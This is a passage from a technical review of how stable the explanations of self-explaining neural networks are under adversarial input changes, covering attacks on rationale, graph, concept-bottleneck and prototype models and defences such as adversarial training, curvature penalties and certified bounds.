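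Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for short sequences of words that, when inserted into any text from a data set, would change which words the network selected without changing the label. One version of the attack aimed to make the selector drop the words it had chosen before, and the other aimed to make it choose only the inserted words. The search had full access to the trained network.

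Zhang and colleagues ran 200 tests, one for each combination of five rationale models, five data sets, two encoders, two kinds of training and the two versions of the attack. The data sets were film, beer and hotel reviews, claims to check against a document, and questions about a passage. All five models proved fragile. The researchers advise against ranking them, because the models pick words by different procedures.

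Results for one model, SPECTRA, on the beer reviews show how differently the two kinds of attack behave:

| Measure | Words found by Zhang and colleagues' search | Hand-written sentences, as in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 91.67%, 91.13% | 91.07%, 76.92% |
| Overlap with human-marked words before and after | 38.56%, 26.94% | 38.30%, 37.04% |
| Inserted words selected | 51.13% | 14.91% |
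| Originally selected words still selected | 58.48% | 83.29% |

The hand-written sentences made the predicted labels worse but barely changed the explanations, while the words found by search changed the explanations but barely affected the labels. Training the original 2016 design to resist attacks on the label did not make its explanations noticeably more stable, and in one case they changed more.

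SPECTRA kept 83.08% of the originally selected words that people had also marked, compared with 58.48% of all the words it had originally selected. Much of the damage to its selection came from dropping words that people had not marked and selecting inserted words.

These changes to the text are easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues inserted five groups of five tokens (words or parts of words), often obvious gibberish, which made a beer review of average length (143 tokens) about 17% longer. Ju and colleagues' synonym test also changed rationales sharply, with much less conspicuous edits. But they searched for new synonyms for each sentence, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the same insertions throughout a data set. The insertions also worked on other models, though less well, so they seem to exploit weaknesses that the models share.

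### Stronger encoders and human-marked words

Using a stronger language model did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues built each model on BERT, a pre-trained language model, and on a GRU, a simpler recurrent network. On the data sets where models select whole sentences, the BERT versions' selections overlapped more with people's before the attack. Under attack, that overlap generally fell by more points than it did for the GRU versions, and the BERT versions selected more text than before.

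The selections were still unstable with BERT, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT makes explanations easier to attack. Their relative figures suggest the opposite, because the BERT versions started with more overlap and lost a smaller fraction of it. A hypothetical fall from 60% to 45% is larger in points than one from 40% to 28%, but smaller as a fraction of the starting value (25% instead of 30%).

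Training on human-marked words didn't keep the selections stable under attack either. The networks learnt to select those words in ordinary texts, but under attack they dropped some of them and selected meaningless ones. Similarly, Chen and colleagues had found that models trained on human-marked rationales lost 4 to 10 points more label accuracy under attack than models trained without them.

### Three suggested causes

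Zhang and colleagues attribute this instability to three known defects of rationale models. The first is poor control over how many words the model selects. The training penalty only encourages the selector to stay near a target share of words, so inserting words into a new text can raise that share well above the target. The VIB model always selects a fixed number of words, and its share changed much less. The change grew when Zhang and colleagues made VIB draw its selection at random, as the other models do. Selecting a fixed number of words doesn't make the choice of words stable, though, because each inserted word that VIB selects displaces one from the original text.

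Another defect is degeneration, which starts early in training, when the selector picks words almost at random. The predictor may learn to predict the label from whatever it receives, including commas, and training then gives the selector no signal to choose better words. An attack can push a trained network back into this behaviour, so that it selects punctuation and still predicts the right label.

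They also point to spurious correlation, where words predict the label without being the reason for it. The labels in the beer data rate only appearance, but a reviewer who likes how a beer looks often likes its taste as well. A network can therefore switch from selecting words about colour to selecting words about flavour and still predict the same label.

Zhang and colleagues report how often these last two problems appeared among the examples that the attack affected:

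| Model | Data | Problem | Share of affected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP (the 2016 design) | Beer reviews | Degeneration | 57.0% |
| FR | Hotel reviews | Degeneration | 66.6% |
| SPECTRA | Claims to check | Degeneration | 60.7% |
| DR | Beer reviews | Spurious correlation | 48.1% |
| RNP | Hotel reviews | Spurious correlation | 68.4% |
| VIB | Questions about a passage | Spurious correlation | 42.6% |

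FR was designed to prevent degeneration, so its result is the most informative. But the table only describes the new selections, which is weaker evidence of why they changed than a direct test would give. Such a test would compare networks that differ in only one of these defects.

### Graph networks that score their edges

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or people joined by messages. A self-explaining graph network has an extractor that gives each edge a score from 0 to 1, and a classifier that predicts the label from the graph with its edges weighted by those scores. The high-scoring edges are the explanation. Many designs penalize large explanations. One design, SMGNN, uses the average edge score as the penalty.

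Researchers have tested whether these explanations change when an attacker alters the graph, when the network is retrained, and when the network takes its own explanation as input. Only the first test measures stability in the sense used for SENN.

### Changing a few edges

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, added or removed a few edges in a graph without changing the predicted label. They did not delete any edge in the original explanation, since that would change the explanation trivially. They then counted how many of the original explanation's edges were missing from the new one.

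In tests of a self-explaining design called GSAT, an attack that changed two edges replaced 69.9% of the explanatory edges on a set of molecules and 57.4% on a set of Reddit discussions. Random changes replaced about 26% on both. The attacker knew which quantity the explanation method minimises but not the method's internal weights. When the attacker had to guess that quantity too, the attack still replaced 47.5% on the molecules and 38.7% on the Reddit discussions.

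Li and colleagues used GSAT to explain a separately trained network, although it is usually part of the network that makes the prediction. They also tested two post-hoc methods, which lost 64.8% of their explanatory edges on the molecules. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) reports similar failures for post-hoc methods. The GSAT figures therefore show that its way of scoring edges is fragile, but not how a network that predicts from its own GSAT scores would respond.

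Adding two edges may also not be a small change to a molecule, since adding even one bond produces a different compound, possibly an impossible one. Li and colleagues required the altered graph to have a similar pattern of connections per node, but a graph that meets this requirement can still represent a different or impossible compound. Adding two interactions to a Reddit discussion is more plausibly a minor change.

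The same group (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* that two earlier defences failed against the 2024 attack, and built a method with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee is modest, but it covers every possible attack of a given size. On one artificial data set, it ensured that an explanation would contain at least two of the five correct edges after an attacker changed 6.2 edges on average.

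### Different explanations from different training runs

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that networks trained on the same data with different random seeds gave inconsistent explanations. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices made in training. In their account, the root cause is redundancy, which means that the explanations include edges the prediction does not need.

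The penalty on size should remove such edges, but it is often too weak. According to Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, the 2025 study traced this to differences between graphs and to the habit of choosing the penalty's strength by accuracy. Suppose one molecule's label depends on six bonds and another's on two. A limit loose enough for the first molecule allows four needless bonds in the second, and each training run can select different ones. Developers who judge by accuracy have little reason to tighten the limit, because the extra bonds rarely cause mistakes. In the example with two equal features, the scores could likewise vary without affecting the output.

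The surplus can be large. On one set of molecules, explanations from GAT, which has no size penalty, covered 89% of the graph by Tai, Liu and colleagues' measure, compared with 20% for SMGNN. The 2025 study also found that combining the explanations of several networks made them more consistent and more accurate. This fits the redundancy account, because combining reduces the influence of edges that only one network happens to include. Using five networks takes about 400% more computation.

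Each explanation may still be accurate for its own network, but a chemist who wants to learn which part of a molecule makes it toxic needs an answer that does not depend on a random seed.

In theory, two perfectly accurate networks can give the same explanation for opposite labels. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes graphs of red and blue nodes, where the label is the more common of the two colours. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node if red is more common and the violet node if blue is. The classifier reads the label from that choice and is always right. Another network can swap green and violet and be just as accurate. Both networks encode the label in their choice of node, as the rationale models did with punctuation, and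 neither explanation includes the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

Azzolin and colleagues showed that real networks can learn such codes. They trained three designs to give punctuation as the explanation for classifying graphs made from film-review sentences. Accuracy was 82.3% to 82.8%, against 83.1% to 84.3% after normal training. Two of the designs gave the intended explanation almost perfectly, but SMGNN matched it much less closely on the test sentences. Like the bird classifier experiment, where the explanations were pieces of cars, this experiment changes the model and tests faithfulness, not stability. But they also found uninformative explanations of this kind in networks that nobody had manipulated, and many standard tests of faithfulness failed to detect them.

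### Running a network on its own explanation

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, kept the data and the trained network fixed. They gave the network its own explanation as a new input and compared the second explanation with the first. They argue that the network should select the same edges again if the explanation contains the information needed for the prediction. This is a reasonable expectation, but it need not hold, since Zhang and colleagues' rationale models predicted the same labels while selecting different words.

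The two explanations often differed, mainly in edges that are unimportant according to the known correct explanations. Tai, Liu and colleagues explain how this happens in a 2026 follow-up. A graph network updates each node by combining information from its neighbours. Lowering an edge's weight reduces the information that passes along it, which changes the nearby nodes. The extractor computes its edge scores from those nodes, so the scores change too.

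One hypothesis is that the network learns a firm signal for or against including some edges, and that the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. Edges with a firm signal would then keep their scores when the surroundings change. In a practical test of this idea, lowering each edge's score in proportion to how much it had changed made the explanations match the correct ones better in all 16 combinations of four designs and four data sets, by up to 3.9 points. Edges whose scores change are evidently less likely to be important.

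A size penalty helps keep needless edges out of the explanation, but too strict a penalty destabilises the edges that the prediction needs. Tai, Liu and colleagues varied the penalty for SMGNN on an artificial data set. With weak penalties, accuracy was around 95% to 97% and the important edges were largely stable. As the penalty grew, the scores of important edges depended more and more on their surroundings. At the strongest setting, these scores depended on their surroundings even more than the scores of unimportant edges did, and accuracy fell to 81%.

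## Making the explanations more stable, and what it costs

SENN's training does not stop the concepts from changing sharply with the input. Researchers have since tried to prevent this by training on attacked images, smoothing the encoder, and computing bounds that hold for every possible attack. Most of these methods make the network less accurate, and hardly any have been tested against attacks designed to defeat them.

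### What a full guarantee needs

Suppose that the concepts never change more than M times as fast as the input, and that the scores never change more than L times as fast as the concepts. The two limits multiply:

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L·M‖x − x′‖

If L is 0.5 and M is 10, an input change of 0.1 changes the concepts by at most 1 and the scores by at most 0.5. The whole explanation, which lists both, changes by at most √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. Because the image version of SENN computes θ(x) directly from the pixels, a designer could also drop L and separately limit how much each of the two networks' outputs can change with the input.

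A small M may be worthless. If h is constant, M is 0, and condition P3 then forces the scores to be constant too. The network gives every image the same label, so the explanation is stable but useless.

Any encoder that tells images apart therefore needs some minimum M. If an image of a 9 and an image of a 2 are 10 apart, and their concept values are 5 apart, M must be at least 0.5. The budget Zheng and colleagues used allows an image to move by 8.4, so even with M at 0.5 the concept values could move by 4.2, most of the way from those of the 9 to those of the 2. With a tenth of the budget, they could move by only 0.42. Such a limit can protect an explanation against faint changes, but it rules out very little at large budgets.

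A useful M is harder to prove for a deep encoder because the limits of successive layers multiply, just as L and M do. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, their combined limit is 1,024, though the true figure may be far lower.

Shreekumar and colleagues constrain the encoder of their security model, XSEC, but this does not necessarily limit changes in the explanation, contrary to their argument. XSEC has a fixed set of masks, each of which picks out a few input features, and it compares each masked input with a prototype. To explain a prediction, it takes the predicted class's few highest-scoring prototypes by similarity and adds up their masks, weighted by those scores. Suppose it uses the top two, and three prototypes score 3.00, 2.01 and 2.00. A tiny change that lifts the third score to 2.02 replaces the second prototype's mask in the explanation with the third's, which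 has a weight of about 2.

XSEC's similarity formula is also steep because it uses the same kind of logarithm as ProtoPNet. If the formula's small constant is 0.0001, the score can change 100 times as fast as the distance to the prototype when that distance is small. XSEC's experiments do not settle how much this matters. They measure stability without changing the inputs, and an unconstrained ProtoPNet also gets a perfect score. When the researchers removed parts of the training loss one at a time, they left the constraint in place. XSEC was 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best competing network on each of the five data sets, but its masks and prototypes may explain the difference.

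### Training a bottleneck model on attacked images

Adversarial training, the usual defence for labels, trains the network to answer attacked inputs correctly. Sinha and colleagues adapted it to the concepts of a bottleneck model. In each round, an inner loop changes every training image step by step, within a limit on the total change, in the direction that most increases the error in its concepts. An outer step then adjusts the network to reduce a sum of the label error and the concept error on the original image and the concept error on the altered one.

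They combined this with a hybrid schedule that trains only the encoder for the first half of the time and then trains the encoder and the label predictor together, at a lower learning rate. Comparing two hybrid networks shows what the attacked images contribute:

| Measure | Data | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted concepts erased | MNIST | 51% | 18% |
| | Birds | 59% | 23% |
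| | X-rays | 54% | 1% |
| Overlap of concepts after the combined attack | MNIST | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| | Birds | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Average change in a reading, combined attack | X-rays | 0.70 | 0.0019 |
| Label error, no attack | MNIST | 1% | 2% |
| | Birds | 21% | 28% |
| | X-rays | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Concept error, no attack | MNIST | 3% | 3% |
| | Birds | 11% | 18% |
| | X-rays | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The defense makes explanations much more stable on every dataset, but it also makes the bird network much less accurate. Sinha and colleagues describe the errors of defended and undefended networks as similar, but the defended bird network mislabels a third more photographs. Even without an attack, it gets about 20 of the 112 concepts wrong in each photograph, compared with about 12 for the undefended network. Its explanations are still not especially stable, since the combined attack removed 39% of the concepts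 it had originally predicted.

The defence remains fairly effective as the attack's budget grows. When the budget on the bird dataset was doubled, the attack erased 99% of targeted concepts in the undefended jointly trained network and 31% in the defended one.

On the X-rays, the defence raises the grade error slightly and makes the readings a little more accurate. But the fall from 0.70 to 0.0019 is a reduction of more than 350 times, so large that it may not come from real stability alone. Some defences leave a network with gradients that don't help a search find harmful changes, even though such changes still exist. Attacking the defended network with images made for the undefended one, or with a search that uses no gradients, would help show whether that happened here.

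Sinha and colleagues tested the defence with their original attacks, which followed the defended network's own gradients but used the same settings as before. The search also stops as soon as the label changes. A network that mislabels more photographs probably classifies many others by a narrow margin, so the search may end early for reasons unrelated to its concepts. An attacker who knew this would put more weight on keeping the label, or back up and try another direction. The true erasure rates could therefore be higher than 18%, 23% and 1%.

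The paper's text describes training on the concept error of the altered image, but the printed algorithm uses the image's label error, so anyone repeating the work also has to choose between them. Some results differ between tables. For the same budget, the erasure rate on MNIST is 18% in one table and 22% in another. For concepts added to the birds, the figures are 23% and 7%, and the 7% looks like a copy of the result for the combined attack.

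### Training ProtoPNet on attacked images

Hoffmann and colleagues used adversarial training on ProtoPNet, but against label errors only. Each altered training photograph came from a single large step along the gradient, with a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They pointed out that this might not help, because their attack on the explanation never changed the label in the first place. It did help:

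| Measure | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, defended | ResNet-34, ordinary | ResNet-34, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 75.8% | 56.3% | 79.6% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy under an attack on the label | 0.0% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Photographs where a prototype match moved | 99.5% | 34.0% | 93.0% | 27.0% |

This is probably because the label and the prototype matches depend on the same internal features. To keep its label unchanged under attack, a network must keep those features fairly stable, which also makes the matches more stable.

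The defence reduces the number of correct classifications by about a quarter. However, the share of test photographs that the network both labels correctly and explains with matches that withstand the attack rises from about 0.4% to 37% with ResNet-18, and from about 6% to 43% with ResNet-34. By that measure, the defence is well worth having. Still, few people would want a bird classifier that is wrong 44% of the time, and the loss of accuracy would be hard to justify in medicine.

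The test was reasonably demanding because training used one-step attacks on the label, whereas the test used 40-step attacks aimed directly at the matches. The network had therefore not simply learnt to resist the attack used in the test. Hoffmann and colleagues did not otherwise adapt the attack to the defended networks.

Their second repair deals with compression artefacts. During training, every photograph had a 50% chance of heavy JPEG compression, whatever species it showed, so the artefacts no longer indicated the species. For ResNet-18, the gap in accuracy between compressed and uncompressed test photographs shrank from 35 percentage points to 1.6.

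This repair has little effect on accuracy. On unaltered photographs, the three networks reached 76.3%, 77.7% and 76.3%, against 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% for ordinary ProtoPNets. In the photographs that Hoffmann and colleagues examined closely, the scores of the top prototypes also became much less erratic, although the problem did not disappear. But the repair works only for disturbances the developer has anticipated. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test these networks against the searched attack, and there is no reason to expect random compression to stop it.

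### Smoother concepts for SENN

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* argues that SENN's encoder should itself be stable, so that similar images of the same class get similar concepts. Its proposal, VaeSENN, replaces the autoencoder with a variational one.

An ordinary autoencoder turns each image into a single point, and training does not constrain the space between the points. A variational autoencoder turns each image into a small cloud. The encoder outputs a centre and a spread for every concept, and the decoder must rebuild the image from a random point in the cloud. A penalty also pulls all the clouds towards one standard bell-shaped distribution. Nearby points should then decode to similar images.

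VaeSENN uses two of these autoencoders. The first rebuilds the image from its code and the correct label, so the code only has to record what the label leaves out, such as the slant of a digit. The second receives this style information and learns the concepts. This should keep handwriting style out of the explanation, where it would distract the reader.

VaeSENN's accuracy is comparable to SENN's on MNIST and CIFAR-10 over a wide range of weights for the gradient penalty. The evidence that its concepts are smoother comes from plots. In a two-dimensional plot of the concepts of 4,000 test images, SENN's showed apparent gaps, while VaeSENN's formed a more continuous shape. When the researchers added noise to the concepts of ten images and decoded the result, VaeSENN's pictures looked more like digits than SENN's did.

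That second test favours VaeSENN, whose decoder was trained on noisy codes. It shows that a small change in the concepts produces a small change in the picture, while an explanation attack needs a small change in the picture to produce a large change in the concepts. A smooth decoder does not prevent this, because the encoder could send two nearly identical 9s to distant points and the decoder could rebuild a 9 from each. A direct test would run the attack of Zheng and colleagues on both networks and compare the resulting changes in the concepts to the distances between natural digits. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* does not report any attacks.

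### Penalising curvature

A different group of repairs comes from work on post-hoc explanations. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, considered explanations based on the gradient of the output. How fast a gradient changes depends on the second derivatives, which form a table called the Hessian. If its size never exceeds H along a path of length d, then

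‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ H·d

With H at 3 and a path of length 0.1, the gradient can change by at most 0.3.

The paper gives three ways to reduce H. The first is weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps the network's weights small. The paper proves that small weights limit the Hessian. The second is to replace ReLUs with softplus units, which have a smooth curve instead of a sharp kink. The designer can choose how sharply the curve bends. The third is to add the size of the Hessian to the training loss. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass per pixel, so Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it from random directions, which takes only two passes.

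They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the explanations of clean and noisy images. With all three measures together, the average correlation between the two gradient maps rose from 0.32 to 0.73. For Integrated Gradients it rose from 0.53 to 0.82. Moderate weight decay even improved accuracy, and accuracy fell only when one of the measures was applied too strongly. Of the repairs described here, this one therefore loses the least accuracy. But these comparisons used random noise, and some of the same researchers had shown in 2019 that a deliberate search for perturbations can change an explanation much more.

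A SENN for tabular data could use the same idea. Its concepts are the inputs, so when the gradient penalty is zero, the relevance scores equal the gradient, and limiting the Hessian also limits how fast the scores can change. In the earlier example with two equal features, the curvature penalty would have penalized the swinging scores, which the gradient penalty did not, because that network's Hessian has a size of about 1,540 at the input (0.505, 0.505).

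Penalising the output's curvature fails to stabilise explanations when the concepts are learnt. If two concepts have equal, fixed scores and their values always add up to the same total, the output has no curvature, but the concepts can still swap values from one image to the next. To prevent this, the penalty would have to act on the encoder's first derivatives.

### Bounds that no attack can exceed

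Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, point out that many defences of a network's predicted labels seemed sound until someone designed an attack against them, and that defences of explanations could fail in the same way. They therefore compute a range that contains every explanation an attacker could produce.

Wicker and colleagues replace each number in the network with an interval. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, the input is (0.5, 0.2), and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. The unit's value is 1.4, and it can move by at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it lies between 0.9 and 1.9. The next layer takes such intervals as input. The method carries them forward to the output and then backward to the gradient, which serves as the explanation. If the worst gradient in the final range is close enough to the original, no attack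 within the limit can succeed. The whole calculation takes about as long as four ordinary predictions.

The intervals are often wider than they need to be. If two units both equal x, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. The excess width builds up from layer to layer. On a set of chest X-rays, an ordinary network resisted the attacks well, but the method could not certify its explanations.

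Wicker and colleagues solved this by adding the width of the final range to the training loss, which makes the network nearly linear around each training example. Only networks trained this way received certificates on all six data sets. Accuracy did not fall on two sets of financial records, but it fell by about 3% on the chest X-rays and 5% on images of skin conditions. On MNIST, it fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the training budget.

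The training made the explanations more stable while keeping them informative. When the researchers deliberately biased the financial data, the explanations from the networks trained this way showed the influence of the sensitive feature more clearly than those from the other networks.

The certificates sometimes rule out little. For one network trained on MNIST, a proof showed that no image could make the explanation resemble a small square in a corner of the picture. That proof doesn't prevent an explanation from changing from the strokes of a 9 to those of a 2. For attacks without a target, the researchers compared the worst-case change with the length of the original gradient and set the limit by eye at a ratio of 2. This limit is lenient, because reversing the sign of every score changes an explanation by exactly twice its length.

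This method and the curvature penalty were both developed for gradient explanations of ordinary networks. In principle, intervals should suit SENN better because its concepts and scores are outputs of the network. The forward half of the calculation would therefore be enough, and it would give a range for every number the reader sees. Training might have a larger downside, however, since narrow ranges would also make it harder for the encoder to tell images apart.

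*Interpretable but Fragile?* does compute certificates for self-explaining networks, namely a concept bottleneck model and a prototype network called PixPNet, but for their labels. It uses randomized smoothing, in which the network classifies many noisy copies of an input and the most common label wins. If the winner gets a share p₁ of the votes, the runner-up gets p₂, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then the winner stays the same for every change smaller than

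R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With shares of 95% and 5% and σ at 0.10, the certified distance R is about 0.16. This distance is measured in the random numbers an image generator starts from, not in pixels. On the bird images, the ordinary network generally had larger certified distances than the bottleneck model.

The same vote could decide whether each concept is present, and the label predictor could then use the results. Every concept would get its own certified distance. The whole explanation would be guaranteed only up to the smallest of these distances, so a single borderline concept among 112 could reduce the guarantee to almost nothing. Each prediction would also need many runs of the network (the label certificates used 1,000).

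### SPECTRA and the figure of 4,200

Sridhar (2026) makes the boldest claim for a defence, reporting that a method called SPECTRA raises the smallest concept change that can alter the label from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original. This method is unrelated to the rationale model of the same name.

SPECTRA applies to bottleneck models with a linear label predictor. For such a model, the distance from a list of concept values to the boundary between two species has a simple formula: the difference between their scores, divided by the length of the difference between their weights. SPECTRA adds a term to the training loss that rewards a large distance, with a weight λ. Sridhar tested it on 15 species from CUB, with all 312 attributes as concepts:

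| λ | Accuracy | Reported smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The claim combines results from two different networks. The network with the figure of 4,250 lost 10.6 points of accuracy, while the one that stayed close to the original accuracy has a figure of 14.30.

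A distance of 4,250 is also impossible. Every concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. A network that correctly classifies 61.6% of photographs from 15 species must use many different labels, and the boundaries between those labels must lie within this space. Even 14.30 looks too high for an average, because two photographs on opposite sides of a boundary are at most 17.7 apart and so cannot both be 14.30 away from it.

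The excess may come from the method of calculation. To turn a photograph of species A into one of species B, B's score only has to rise above A's. The paper's main formula instead requires all the other species to end up tied just below B, however low they started. This can make the change far larger than necessary. The formula also does not check whether the resulting concept values lie between 0 and 1.

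SPECTRA does little to stabilize the encoder, the part of the network that processes the image. Its new loss term uses human-annotated concept values and the final layer's weights, so its gradient never reaches the encoder. Sridhar argues that protection against changes to the concepts also protects against changes to the pixels. One step of this argument is sound. If concepts change at most M times as fast as the input, a concept change of size c needs an input change of at least c/M. This is the encoder's half of the combined bound, but SPECTRA has no term that lowers M.

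The paper goes further and states that a larger concept change always needs a larger input change. A simple counterexample is an encoder whose first concept equals the first input feature and whose second concept equals a tenth of the second input feature. Changing the first concept by 1 takes an input change of 1, but changing the second by 0.5 takes an input change of 5.

The paper's attacks try to change the label. As with Chen and Zhao's digit network, protecting the label may leave the explanation more exposed to attack. If the distance to the nearest boundary really rose from 0.46 to 3, an attacker who controlled the concepts could completely reverse any eight attributes, a change of √8 or about 2.8, without changing the label.
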